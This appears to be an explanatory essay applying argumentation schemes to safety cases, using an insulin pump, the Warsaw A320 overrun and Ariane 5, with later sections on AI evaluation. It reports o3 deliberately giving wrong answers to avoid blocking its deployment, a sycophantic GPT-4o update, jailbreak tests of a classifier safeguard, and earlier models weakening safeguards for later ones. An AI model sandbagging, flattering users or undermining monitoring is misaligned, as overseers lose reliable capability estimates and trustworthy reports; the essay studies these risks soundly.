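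Deliberate underperformance, often called sandbagging, is the corresponding problem for tests of capability. Suppose a test would reveal a capability 90 per cent of the time in a model that tries, but there is a 20 per cent chance that a capable model would hold back throughout. The test would then detect the capability only 72 per cent of the time. Starting from an even chance that the model has the capability, finding nothing leaves a 22 per cent probability that it does, compared with 9 per cent if a capable model were certain to try. Further testing cannot reduce that probability below about 17 per cent. The 20 per cent is invented, and nobody has a well-supported figure for a model in ordinary use. But a reviewer has reason to raise the possibility, because in the study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, o3 sometimes gave wrong answers on purpose after reading that a high score could prevent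 its deployment.

Testers can estimate their power to detect sandbagging much as the pump's developer could, by planting examples of it. Jordan Taylor and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute did this in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). One team prepared five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and a second team tried but could not reliably tell these from the others. Additional training with a single correct demonstration of the task was more effective and brought out the hidden performance. But it sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score afterwards did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

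That ambiguity does little harm to an inability argument. If a short course of training gives a model a dangerous skill, the developer can no longer say that the skill is out of reach, whatever the reason for the earlier low score. A harder problem is that the training needed a correct demonstration, which testers may not have when few people possess the skill. The planted behaviour may also be easier to remove than behaviour that arises by itself, just as planted faults may be easier to find.

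## How can an argument show that a mitigation prevents a hazard?

If testers cannot show that a system lacks a fault or a dangerous skill, its developer can add a mitigation, a measure meant to prevent a hazard or limit the harm from it. The pump's final check against maxDose is one example. The claim that this check prevents overdoses is causal, so signs and correlations are not enough to support it. A falling barometer is a good sign of a storm, but holding the needle up would not prevent the storm. Blair asked in *Walton's Argumentation Schemes For Presumptive Reasoning* how Walton's argument from sign differs from his argument from cause to effect. One possible answer is that a sign can indicate an event without causing it.

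### From causes to prevention

Macagno, Walton and Reed give the scheme from cause to effect as follows:

- Premise: generally, if A occurs, then B will (or might) occur.
- Premise: in this case, A occurs (or might occur).
- Conclusion: in this case, B will (or might) occur.

Arthur Hastings had already attached four questions to arguments of this kind, and *Causal argument* (Hahn, Bluhm and Zenker, 2017) reproduces them. Is A the true cause of B? How probable is B, given the correlation between A and B? Is A sufficient to produce B? Could other factors interfere?

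ICAR, a French research laboratory, distinguishes arguments that use a causal link from arguments that establish one. A common way to establish a link is Walton's argument from correlation to cause, in which A and B are positively correlated and the arguer concludes that A causes B. It has three critical questions:

- Is there really a correlation between A and B?
- Is there any reason to think that it is more than a coincidence?
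- Could some third factor be causing both?

Suppose hospitals whose pumps have a dose limit report fewer overdoses. Those hospitals may also train their nurses better, and that third factor could explain the difference.

A developer who defends a mitigation argues that something will *not* happen, and a simple reversal of the cause-to-effect scheme doesn't work. "If the program orders too large a dose, the wearer gets an overdose; the check stops such orders; so there will be no overdose" has the form "if p then q; not p; therefore not q". Logicians call this denying the antecedent, and it is invalid, because the overdose could come about in another way. The argument works only if the hazard cannot occur without the pathway that the mitigation blocks:

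- Premise: hazard H can occur only through pathway P.
- Premise: mitigation M blocks P.
- Conclusion: H will not occur.

Four questions follow from this form:

| Question | What it tests | Example: the pump's check against maxDose |
|---|---|---|
| Are there other pathways to the hazard? | The premise that H needs P | The motor could keep running after it has delivered the dose |
| Does the mitigation work when demanded? | The premise that M blocks P | The released version of the program could lack the check |
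| Can one event defeat several mitigations? | Any claim that a second mitigation will catch what the first one misses | A processor fault could disable both the check and an overdose alarm |
| Does the mitigation create a hazard of its own? | The further step from "H will not occur" to "the system is safe" | A wearer who needs an unusually large dose gets too little insulin |

Developers may find it natural to explain only how a mitigation works. Hahn, Bluhm and Zenker describe Oestermeier and Hesse's study of everyday texts, in which 78.2 per cent of causal arguments cited a mechanism and no other type reached 4 per cent. A detailed account of how the mitigation works supports the premise that it blocks the pathway to the hazard, but does not rule out other pathways.

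The conclusion that the hazard "will not occur" is also too strong for most mitigations. Bishop and Bloomfield suggest qualifying it with a probability. For example, a developer might argue that a plant is safe provided that at least two feed pumps are always available, then separately calculate how likely that assumption is to fail. The final claim might be that the plant has a 0.999 chance of operating safely in a given year.

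### The overrun at Warsaw

A hazard that a mitigation creates is easy to overlook, because the argument that the mitigation prevents the original hazard can be correct. This happened with the Lufthansa Airbus A320 that overran the runway at Warsaw on 14 September 1993.

An aircraft slows down after landing with the help of ground spoilers, wing panels that destroy lift, and thrust reversers, which redirect engine thrust forwards. Both are dangerous in the air. When a thrust reverser deployed in flight on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 in 1991, all 223 people on board died. The designers of the A320, which was already in service by then, had made both systems depend on signs that the aircraft was on the ground. According to the *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994), the reversers deployed only when a load of at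 least 6,300 kg compressed the shock absorber of each main landing gear. The spoilers extended under the same condition, or when the wheels on both sides were turning faster than 72 knots. The crew could not override either rule.

Other pilots had reported windshear, a sudden change in the wind, so the crew approached about 20 knots faster than usual. The pilot banked to the right to counter a crosswind. The wind had been changing direction, and at touchdown the tailwind was 18 knots, well above the aircraft's limit of 10. The flight recorder shows what followed:

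| Time after first contact | Distance along the 2,800 m runway | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 770 m | The right main gear touches down |
| 9 seconds | 1,525 m | The left main gear touches down |
| 11 seconds | 1,680 m | The spoilers are fully out |
| 14 seconds | 1,900 m | The reversers reach full power |
| 31 seconds | 2,800 m | The aircraft leaves the runway at 72 knots |
| 34 seconds | 2,890 m | It hits an embankment |

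One of the pilots and one passenger died, out of 70 people on board.

In Yuan and Kelly's short account, the whole braking system could not work until both wheels had landed. The Commission is inconsistent about the wheel brakes, stating in one place that they did not depend on the shock absorbers and in another that compressing the shock absorbers armed all three systems. Either way, the wheel brakes began to work only about four seconds after the left gear touched down, and the tyres were probably sliding on a layer of water.

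The Commission found that the aircraft was serviceable. The logic worked as its designers intended, and neither the spoilers nor the reversers deployed in the air. The harm occurred because the logic also blocked them on the ground, after the aircraft had landed but before its sensors registered the landing.

A reviewer can look for this situation by asking when the mitigation might block something the system needs. Asking whether the mitigation creates a hazard is too broad to lead there. For the A320, the reviewer would look for landings in which one shock absorber stays extended and the wheels are slow to spin up. Light, banked and wet landings are obvious candidates. This is easier to see in hindsight, but a reviewer could work it out from the logic without foreseeing that particular storm.

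The spoiler logic also shows how one event can defeat two safeguards. Accepting either shock absorber compression or wheel speed as evidence of landing can protect against a false "in the air" signal, but a wheel that barely touches a wet runway neither compresses its shock absorber nor spins up quickly.

The Commission recommended that Airbus study a way to use the spoilers and reversers in an emergency, whatever the sensors indicate. Such an override would reopen the pathway that the logic was meant to block, so a reviewer would have to ask the same four questions about the override.

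### Fault trees and shared causes

Engineers often map the pathways to a hazard in a fault tree. The hazard is at the top, with its possible causes below, joined by gates. An AND gate means that all the events below it must happen to cause the event above it, and an OR gate means that any one is enough.

Suppose the hazard is that the pump delivers more than maxDose. This happens if the program computes an excessive dose AND the check misses it, OR if the motor delivers more than the program ordered. If the program computes an excessive dose once in 10,000 doses, the check misses one in 100 of those, and the motor overruns once in a million doses, the probability of the hazard is about 2 in a million per dose.

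The tree is a causal model because it predicts what would happen if somebody changed the pump. Removing the check would raise the figure to about 101 in a million, while a perfect motor would lower it to 1 in a million. Yuan and Kelly attach four questions to an argument from such a tree, and each exposes a different weakness here:

- Does the tree represent the causes accurately? It leaves out the possibility that a nurse enters the wrong maxDose, so that the check works perfectly and lets an overdose through.
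- Are the root causes independent? A memory fault might corrupt both the computed dose and the limit that the program compares it with.
- Are the probabilities of the root causes accurate? The figure for the program may come from tests that all used steady blood sugar.
- Does the historical record support the result? With a dose every ten minutes, a thousand pumps would deliver about 105 excessive doses a year. Field data could soon reveal a large error in the estimate, provided that the pumps record what they deliver and not only what the program orders.

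Yuan and Kelly's own example needs a further question about units, which the four questions don't cover. Its premise is a "probability of failure on demand" of 0.13 × 10⁻³ *per annum*, and its conclusion is that the probability is less than 0.001 per annum. But a probability of failure on demand applies to each demand, not to each year.

The independence question can change the answer most. Suppose two barriers protect against a hazard, and each fails once in 100 demands. If they fail independently, both fail with probability 0.01 × 0.01, or once in 10,000 demands. Now suppose 5 per cent of each barrier's failures have a cause that defeats both. Such a cause occurs with probability 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005. The remaining failures coincide with probability (0.95 × 0.01)², or about 0.00009. The total is about 0.00059, or roughly 6 in 10,000 demands.

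| Share of failures common to both barriers | Joint failures per 10,000 demands |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 |
| 1% | 2.0 |
| 5% | 5.9 |
| 10% | 10.8 |
| 20% | 20.6 |

Adding a third barrier of the same quality would reduce the joint failure rate to one in a million if all three were independent. If the same 5 per cent of failures defeat all three, the third barrier reduces the rate only from 5.9 to 5.0 in 10,000. The developer would do better to remove the shared cause.

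Joint failures are usually too rare for developers to measure these shares by testing. Reviewers therefore look for things the barriers have in common, such as a power supply, a maintenance team or a specification. Yuan and Kelly cite the Ariane 5 rocket, whose backup software was a copy of the main software and failed in the same way. They suggest that asking whether the replicas had different designs might have prevented the accident. That may be too hopeful, because two different designs can still fail together if both follow the same mistaken specification. The safety argument itself can have the same problem, so Bishop and Bloomfield advise developers who support a claim with two chains of argument to avoid assumptions common to both.

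### Interventions and counterfactuals

According to David Papineau's *The Statistical Nature of Causation*, James Woodward counts X as a cause of Y if altering X by an intervention would change the probability of Y. An intervention is a way of altering X that is statistically independent of the other causes of Y. By this standard, a mitigation prevents a hazard to the extent that installing it by an intervention would make the hazard less likely. Giving a dose limit to randomly chosen hospitals would meet this standard. Comparing hospitals that chose to buy the limit with hospitals that did not would fail to meet it, because the hospitals that bought it may also have better training.

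An accident happens only once, so investigators have to ask what would have happened if something had been different. At Warsaw, the recorded speeds imply an average deceleration of about 1.9 m/s² between the left gear's touchdown and the end of the runway. If the aircraft had slowed at that rate from the moment the right gear touched, it would have needed about 1,990 of the remaining 2,030 metres, so without the delay it might just have stopped in time. The same reasoning applies to the crew's decisions. The Commission estimated that excess ground speed lengthened the landing roll by about 40 per cent, and without that excess the aircraft would probably have stopped on the runway despite the delay.

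Both the logic and the speed were therefore causes in this sense. The Commission named the crew's decisions as the cause and said that the design affected their actions. Hahn, Bluhm and Zenker quote the computer scientist Judea Pearl's remark that causes are "the target of credit and blame" as well as "the carriers of physical flow and control". A safety argument about the next landing needs the physical sense, in which a design feature matters even if nobody is to blame for it. In *Analysing the 1993 Warsaw Accident with a WB-Graph* (1997), Michael Höhl and Peter Ladkin applied counterfactual tests to the whole accident and pointed out that the position of the embankment was also a causal factor, although the Commission's statement of causes omits it.

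Unlike critical questions, a formal causal analysis can quantify how much a mitigation reduces a risk and can sometimes correct for a third factor. But the analysis starts from a list of variables that somebody has drawn up, so no calculation on the pump's fault tree would reveal that the tree omits the nurse. Asking about other pathways prompts the reviewer to look for variables that the model lacks. Hahn, Bluhm and Zenker think that statistical methods for inferring causes go well beyond Walton's three questions about correlation, and they propose drawing new critical questions for everyday use from those methods.

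### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, makes a more basic objection in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). She argues that many accidents arise from interactions between parts that all work as specified, and from the way organisations control those parts, rather than from chains of component failures. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999. Its legs probably produced a brief signal when they unfolded, as engineers knew they could, and the software treated it as a landing and shut down the engines too early.

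The Warsaw accident fits her description well. A fault tree built only from events such as "spoiler jams" or "reverser breaks" would not include what happened there. Bishop and Bloomfield's model of software failure has a related gap, because they define an error as a departure from the design intent, and the A320's logic matched that intent exactly.

Defenders of fault trees can answer that an event in a tree does not have to be a failure. Engineers can include "Spoilers stay retracted after landing" and put the light touchdown and the wet runway beneath it. This seems right, but somebody has to think of the event first. Leveson's own method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, helps more with that. For every command in a system, the analyst asks whether it would be dangerous to give it, to withhold it, to give it too early or too late, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. Asking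 whether the command to extend the spoilers could come too late leads fairly directly to what happened in the Warsaw accident.

These prompts work much like critical questions, so the two approaches can be combined. A developer could use Leveson's method to search for pathways and for hazards that a mitigation might create, then use the prevention scheme to argue about each one. Her objection still applies to probabilities calculated from the tree, because nobody has a reliable failure rate for an interaction that engineers have only just thought of.

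### A safeguard with and without

For AI models, developers can sometimes carry out the intervention that Woodward's definition calls for. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic tested a safeguard against jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model give harmful help that it would normally refuse. The safeguard consists of two further models, one to screen what the user writes and one to screen the answer. The researchers ran 10,000 artificially generated jailbreak prompts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with and without the safeguard. The jailbreaks succeeded 86 per cent of the time without it and 4.4 per cent of the time with it.

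The researchers themselves turned the safeguard on and used the same prompts with and without it, so a third factor is unlikely to explain the difference. The result supports the causal claim that, for this model and prompts like these, the safeguard stops about 95 per cent of the jailbreaks that would otherwise succeed. The researchers also checked for harm from the safeguard, and found that the model's refusal rate for ordinary requests was about 0.4 percentage points higher with it.

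The result is weaker evidence about real attackers, who can change their prompts once they encounter the safeguard. When Anthropic invited the public to attack a protected model in February 2025, four of the 339 participants got past all eight levels of the challenge. The two screening models may also miss the same harmful content, because the researchers trained both on examples generated from the same written list of permitted and forbidden content. A gap in that list could let a harmful request past one model and the answer past the other.

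## When does a safety argument still hold for a new version of a system?

Anthropic measured its safeguard against jailbreaks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since replaced. A developer who cites the 95 per cent figure for a newer model is arguing from analogy. Walton (2010), in *Similarity, precedent and argument from analogy*, gives the simplest version of the scheme:

- Premise: generally, case C1 is similar to case C2.
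- Premise: A is true in C1.
- Conclusion: A is true in C2.

Walton attaches three critical questions to it:

- Do C1 and C2 differ in ways that would weaken the argument?
- Is A the right conclusion to draw about C1?
- Is there some other case C3 that is also similar to C1, but about which we should draw a different conclusion?

Argument from precedent relies on an earlier decision. Slightly condensed, it runs:

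- Premise: in an earlier case C1, somebody applied rule R and reached finding F.
- Premise: the new case C2 is similar to C1 in the relevant respects.
- Conclusion: whoever decides C2 should apply R and reach F.

Walton treats argument from precedent as a kind of argument from analogy. Stevens (2016) treats it as an analogy combined with a rule that the court must follow the earlier decision if the two cases are legally the same. A reviewer can therefore ask whether the cases agree in the respects that mattered to the earlier decision, whether that decision depended on R, and whether anything obliges us to follow it.

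Law and engineering differ on the last question. A court may have to follow a decision it thinks was wrong, but an engineer who learns that an earlier approval was a mistake has no reason to repeat it. Some safety regulators do use precedent. In the United States, the maker of a medical device can often bring it to market by showing that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. If that device was cleared the same way, small differences can add up until the newest device has little in common with the last one examined thoroughly.

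Larson, who studied American judges' arguments, found that putting an argument from precedent in the proper form is not enough to shift the burden of proof to sceptics. The same should apply when a developer says that a new version is much like the old one.

### Similar in what respect?

Two cases can look completely different and still be alike in the way that matters, so an analogy can't be judged just by counting similarities. In *Popov v. Hayashi*, a Californian court had to decide who owned a valuable baseball that a player had hit into the crowd. One fan had almost caught it when a mob knocked him down, and another fan picked it up. Law professors cited old cases about hunters of foxes, ducks and whales. Walton explains that a baseball is not much like a fox, but in each case somebody was trying to catch something when another party interfered.

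A similarity can give an analogy no support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the example of swans and line segments. "Has the same colour as" has the same logical properties as "is the same length as", but the fact that swans of one colour gather in groups does not suggest that line segments of equal length do. A difference can even strengthen an analogy. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, so simple life might exist on Mars. Ancient Mars was warmer than Mars is today, and so less like Antarctica, but the argument is stronger for ancient Mars because cold makes life less likely.

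The philosopher Mary Hesse required that the two cases in an analogy have no essential difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that what is essential depends on the argument. It describes Paul Bartha's alternative, which starts by asking what connected the known features to the conclusion in the original case. Whatever that connection relied on is critical, and the analogy fails if the new case is known to lack it.

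Deciding whether a safety argument still holds for a new version of a system means listing the features of the system and its surroundings that the original reasoning used, then checking each one in the new version. Other features can change without affecting the argument.

### Ariane 5's first flight

The European rocket Ariane 5 first flew on 4 June 1996. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), it veered off course after about 40 seconds, broke up and exploded.

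The rocket steered using an inertial reference system, a unit that measures attitude and movement. It carried two with identical hardware and software, one active and one as a backup. Their design was practically the same as on Ariane 4. The part of the software that aligned the sensors before launch kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, although it no longer served a purpose. It calculated a value related to the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit integer, which cannot be larger than 32,767.

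Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4. About 37 seconds into the sequence the value became too large to convert, and the backup unit shut itself down. The active unit did the same about 0.05 seconds later and sent out diagnostic data. The main computer treated this as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.

The designers had considered this kind of error. They found seven variables whose conversion might fail, and protected four of them. They left three unprotected, to limit the computer's workload, because they reasoned that those values were either physically limited or had a large safety margin. The premises behind that decision, and behind the later reuse of the unit, were roughly these:

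| Premise | On Ariane 4 | On Ariane 5 |
|---|---|---|
| The conversion works if the value fits into 16 bits | True | True |
| The trajectory keeps the value well inside that range while the alignment software runs | True | False |
| The alignment software must run after lift-off, to allow a quick restart if the countdown stops late | True, and useful once, in 1989 | False, because the launch preparations differ |
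| A unit that detects an error can safely shut down, because the other one will take over | True only for random hardware faults | True only for random hardware faults |

The second premise failed when the rocket changed. The fourth was already just as weak on Ariane 4, but nothing had exposed the weakness there. Asking Walton's second question, whether the conclusion was right in the original case, might have revealed it. Ariane 4's flights showed that the unit worked on Ariane 4's trajectory, but not how the pair of units would cope with a software error.

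Asking Walton's first question, about differences, should lead engineers to the second premise. But the two rockets differed in many ways, and engineers who knew the trajectory had changed could still miss why that mattered to this software unless they saw the premise itself. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board found no justification in the source code for leaving the three variables unprotected, and concluded that the volume of documents had in effect hidden the assumption from outside reviewers. The project partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit against it. A ground test with simulated flight data would have revealed the failure.

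A more precise question for reused components is "What range of values did the original argument rely on, and does the new system stay inside it?" The Board similarly recommended that the project identify every implicit assumption about such values and check it against the limits of the equipment. A "large margin" also needs to be stated as a number. If the value grew in proportion to horizontal velocity, even a fourfold margin on Ariane 4 would have been too small for Ariane 5.

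The Ariane 5 project kept the alignment software from Ariane 4 for commonality. The inquiry board presumed this was because it seemed unwise to change software that worked well. That concern is reasonable because changes introduce faults, but putting unchanged software into a different rocket is also a change. In *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues suggest that Ariane 5 may be a case of faulty analogy. They propose a program that checks whether an argument is missing a statement that the differences are minor. But the Ariane engineers could have supplied that statement in good faith.

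### Tracing a change through the argument

Kelly and McDermid, in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, use the GSN diagram to find out what a change affects. Their method has five steps:

1. Recognise that something has challenged the safety case, such as a design change or a surprising failure rate.
2. Put a cross on the boxes in the diagram that it challenges directly.
3. Follow the links from those boxes to see what else may be damaged.
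4. Decide how to repair the argument.
5. Repair it from the highest damaged claim downwards, until the claims again connect to evidence.

A challenge to an item of evidence spreads upwards to the claims that rely on it. A challenge to a piece of context, such as the limits within which an aircraft may fly, also spreads downwards, because every claim below inherits that context. These rules deliberately mark everything that the change might affect, and the engineer then decides which parts are unaffected and records why. Repairing the argument can undermine other parts of it, so the engineer has to trace the effects of the repair too.

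In one example, a nuclear reactor's trip system must respond in less than five seconds. An analysis of its program puts the slowest response at 2.7 seconds, and separate tests also support the five-second claim. Someone then finds a flaw in the analysis tool. The engineer crosses out the analysis results and the claim based directly on them, then traces the effect up to the five-second claim, which the tests still support. The best repair is probably to rerun the analysis with a corrected tool. If the new result is 2.9 seconds, the engineer has to restate the 2.7-second claim, but the five-second claim still holds. Kelly and McDermid compare such a safety margin to a car's crumple zone.

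A safety argument can also stop holding when the system hasn't changed. Kelly and McDermid describe train drivers who hear a warning buzzer so often that they cancel it by instinct. The buzzer still works, but the argument depends on the assumption that drivers will respond to it.

The rules would have treated Ariane 5's new trajectory as a change of context and marked every claim that depended on it, but only if the diagram had included the trajectory. The partners had left it out of the specification. Kelly and McDermid acknowledge that their method depends on how well the diagram matches the rest of the safety case, and that the diagram leaves out some dependencies, such as those between two items of evidence.

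### Proven in use

A developer who reuses a component may prefer to argue from its record. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, allows a developer to treat a component as "proven in use". Its main conditions are, in outline:

- The component has a restricted and clearly specified function.
- The record comes from the same configuration of the component.
- The earlier conditions of use were the same as the new ones or sufficiently close, and the developer has analysed the effect of any difference.
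- The documented experience shows that dangerous faults are unlikely enough for the new use.

Showing that these conditions hold answers most of Yuan and Kelly's questions about historical data in advance. It would have been hard to show that the Nimrod's thirty years of service met the second condition, because the aircraft had been modified. Ariane's inertial unit met the second condition fairly well but failed the third.

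The fourth would also have been hard to satisfy. Ariane 4 flew 116 times before it retired in 2003. Its alignment software ran for 40 seconds of each flight, or less than 80 minutes in total. The standard's least demanding target for a function in continuous use is fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence from the record alone takes about 300,000 hours without a failure.

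### From one AI model to the next

When a developer changes ten lines of the pump's program, an engineer can read them and work out which claims they affect. Retraining a language model may change billions of parameters, and an engineer could predict almost nothing about the model's new behavior from a list of those changes. Under Kelly and McDermid's rules, all test results about the model are then open to challenge. Claims about its surroundings, such as who has access to it, may still hold.

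In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou asked two versions of GPT-4 whether numbers were prime. Accuracy fell from 84 per cent in the March 2023 version to 51 per cent in the June version, roughly chance level, while GPT-3.5 improved at the same task. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that a change in behaviour is not the same as a loss of capability. This distinction affects which claims to recheck after an update, because a claim that a model refuses harmful requests depends on its behaviour, whereas an inability argument depends on its capability.

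In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o days after releasing it because the model had become sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter users and agree with them. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own, and that its evaluations and a trial with users had gone well. But its release process included no test for sycophancy so, as with Ariane 5, the tests did not cover what had changed.

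Neither case shows how often results carry over, but a reviewer can calculate what a guess implies. Suppose a good test finds no dangerous capability, which lowers the probability that the model has one from 50 to 9 per cent, and that each retraining has a one in five chance of making the result irrelevant, which returns the probability to 50 per cent. The probability is then about 17 per cent after one retraining and about 29 per cent after three. It could rise further, because developers are trying to make their models more capable.

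Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro deals with this by setting an alert threshold below each critical capability level (CCL), the level at which the company thinks a model could pose a severe risk. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), if a model stays below the alert threshold, any models that the company builds before its next scheduled round of tests "are assumed not to reach that CCL". Written out, the argument is:

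- Premise: the tested model is below the alert threshold.
- Premise: no model developed before the next round of tests will improve enough to cross the gap between the threshold and the CCL.
- Conclusion: no model developed before then reaches the CCL.

This is better than a bare appeal to similarity, because it expects the next model to be more capable and leaves a safety margin. The critical question is whether the margin is wide enough. Suppose the relevant ability can be expressed as a quantity that doubles at a steady rate:

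| Time between tests | Growth if ability doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.7 times |
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 2.8 times |
| 12 months | 3.3 times | 8 times |

A threshold at half the critical level would be safe for six months at the slower rate but not at the faster one. So the argument relies on progress staying within the expected range of rates, much as the Ariane argument relied on velocity staying within a certain range. A sudden jump in ability would defeat the argument at either rate.

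The external reviewers' more basic concern is that the developer is working to improve abilities that the safety case assumes the model lacks, because awareness of its own situation and some of the skills that underlie stealth also make a model a more useful product. The reviewers recommend stating in the safety case what observed behaviour would invalidate it. They also could not tell whether the "AI model" in DeepMind's case meant the language model alone or included its tools, long-term memory and guardrails. Without knowing that, a reviewer can't tell whether adding long-term memory creates a new version.

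Anthropic used a different rule for Claude Opus 4.1, which it released in August 2025, less than three months after Claude Opus 4. Its policy at the time required a full assessment of any model "notably more capable" than the last one to be fully assessed. A model qualified if automated tests showed an improvement equivalent to at least four times the effective computing power, or if six months of further training and similar improvements had accumulated. Anthropic reported in its addendum to the Opus 4 system card that Opus 4.1 met neither condition, though the company ran some tests anyway.

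Comparing each model with the last fully assessed one, instead of its immediate predecessor, prevents the gradual drift that can occur with medical devices. The rule's weakness is that it relies on a fourfold increase in computing power, a general measure of progress, so it could miss a small update that barely changes general scores but teaches the model one dangerous skill or makes it less likely to refuse harmful requests. Even short tests for those particular changes would be more informative than a high overall similarity.

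Anthropic's sabotage risk reports assess whether a model might undermine the company's work from within. The reports on Claude Opus 4 in 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026 reached nearly the same verdict, that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR reviewed both reports and broadly agreed. The developer may have had to replace some of the old argument's premises to reach the later verdict, so a similar verdict does not show that the old argument still works. A reviewer of the later report would want to know which evidence was new and which came from earlier models.

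An earlier AI model could also undermine the safety argument for a later one, a problem Ariane's engineers did not face because Ariane 4 could not have tampered with the tests for Ariane 5. The external reviewers of DeepMind's case describe how a current model could weaken the developer's safety measures, either deliberately or because staff come to rely on it too much, and how a later model could then exploit the weakness. If an earlier model helped to write the monitoring software, a developer who retests only the new model may miss damage to the safeguards around it, so the claims about those safeguards need rechecking too.

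## How does a decision to deploy follow from claims about safety?

A developer who has rechecked every claim about a new version still has to decide whether to release it. The claim that a pump is acceptably safe does not imply that it should be issued to patients. A hospital has no reason to buy a safe pump that works no better than a syringe and costs fifty times as much. Conversely, doctors prescribe chemotherapy drugs, which are far from safe, because untreated cancer is worse.

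To get from a description to an action, the arguer needs a premise about what somebody wants. Walton's scheme for practical reasoning adds one. Trevor Bench-Capon and Katie Atkinson, in *Argumentation Schemes: From Informal Logic to Computational Models*, give it in this form:

- Premise: G is a goal for agent *a*.
- Premise: doing action A is sufficient for *a* to achieve G.
- Conclusion: *a* ought to do A.

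It has four critical questions:

- Are there other ways to achieve G?
- Is it possible to do A?
- Does *a* have other goals that matter here?
- Does A have other consequences?

A safety case mostly helps answer the question about other consequences. It may also help answer the question about feasibility, if the pump is safe only when nurses have more training than the hospital can provide.

Argument from consequences is simpler and needs no stated goal. In Walton, Reed and Macagno's 2008 book, the arguer says that we should do A because it will plausibly have good consequences, or that we should not because it will plausibly have bad ones. The critical questions are how likely the consequences are, what evidence supports the prediction, and whether there are consequences of the opposite kind. A doctor can argue for the pump because it will prevent dangerously low blood sugar at night, and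 a colleague can argue against it because it will cause some overdoses. Both arguments may be good, and the scheme provides no way to weigh them against each other.

### Circumstances, goals and values

Bench-Capon and Atkinson think that "goal" in Walton's scheme is ambiguous. Suppose someone travels to London to see a friend, John, who is about to leave the country. The goal could be to be in London, to see John, or to keep up the friendship. If John turns out to be in Manchester, the trip still achieves the first of these goals but not the others. Telephoning him is an alternative only if the goal is the friendship. Their fuller scheme therefore separates what Walton's runs together:

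- In circumstances R,
- we should perform action A,
- to reach new circumstances S,
- which will realise goal G,
- which will promote value V.

A value here is the reason for wanting the goal. Two colleagues who have to get to a conference in Paris share a goal, but one wants to fly because it is quicker and the other wants to take the train because it is more pleasant. They can choose differently even if they agree on every fact.

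Bench-Capon and Atkinson attach sixteen critical questions to the scheme, which they found by questioning each element and each link between elements. The questions fall into four groups according to what they challenge:

| What the question challenges | Questions |
|---|---|
| The facts | Are the circumstances true? Are they possible? Is the action possible? |
| The predicted effects | Will the action have the stated consequences? Are those consequences possible? Will they bring about the goal? Is the goal achievable? |
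| The values | Does the goal promote the value? Is the value legitimate? Does a side effect harm this value? Does one harm another value? Does the action promote some other value? |
| The alternatives | Could something else bring about the same consequences, the same goal or the same value? Does the action rule out another one that would promote some other value? |

The alternatives row combines three separate questions. The scheme was meant for software. Atkinson and colleagues (2006) write in *Computational Representation of Practical Argument* that their model supports decisions in systems of several interacting programs and is not meant to describe or prescribe how people reason. A hospital board can still use the scheme as a checklist, but its designers did not claim it was suited to that purpose.

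### Whether to issue the pump

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 diabetic patients who inject insulin (the circumstances) and is thinking of giving each of them an insulin pump (the action). They would then wear the pumps day and night (the new circumstances) and have fewer serious episodes of low blood sugar (the goal), which would improve their health (the value).

The safety case answers one of the sixteen questions, the one about side effects that harm patients' health. The fault tree for the pump implied about 105 excessive doses a year among a thousand wearers. If one in 50 of those doses does serious harm, the pump causes about two serious overdoses a year. If it also prevents 30 serious episodes, the hospital seems to have a strong argument for issuing it.

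The questions about alternatives complicate this. Patients could keep injecting and wear a sensor that sounds an alarm when their blood sugar drops. The hospital could also give the pump to the 300 patients at greatest risk and the sensor to everyone else. With invented but plausible figures, the options might compare like this:

| Option | Serious episodes prevented per year | Serious overdoses caused per year | Net benefit |
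|---|---|---|---|
| Pump for everyone | 30 | 2 | 28 |
| Alarm sensor for everyone | 27 | 0 | 27 |
| Pump for the 300 at greatest risk, sensor for the rest | 32 | 0.6 | About 31 |

The mixed option comes out best because the pump helps the patients at greatest risk more than the sensor does, and helps the others less. The pump's safety case doesn't cover sensors, so someone who read only that case would not learn this.

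Subtracting overdoses from prevented episodes also involves a value judgement that harm from a faulty pump counts the same as harm from diabetes. Some doctors would give more weight to harm that their own treatment caused.

### The rule inside "acceptably safe"

The word "acceptably" brings a value judgement into the safety case itself. In Britain, the usual rule is that risk must be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). It follows a 1949 court decision about a miner killed by a rock fall, which said that an employer may stop reducing a risk when the sacrifice involved would be grossly disproportionate to it. Written out, the argument is:

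- Premise: the pump's remaining risk is R.
- Premise: every further measure would cost grossly more than the risk reduction is worth.
- Premise: a risk is acceptable if that is so, provided that it is not intolerably high to begin with.
- Conclusion: the pump's remaining risk is acceptable.

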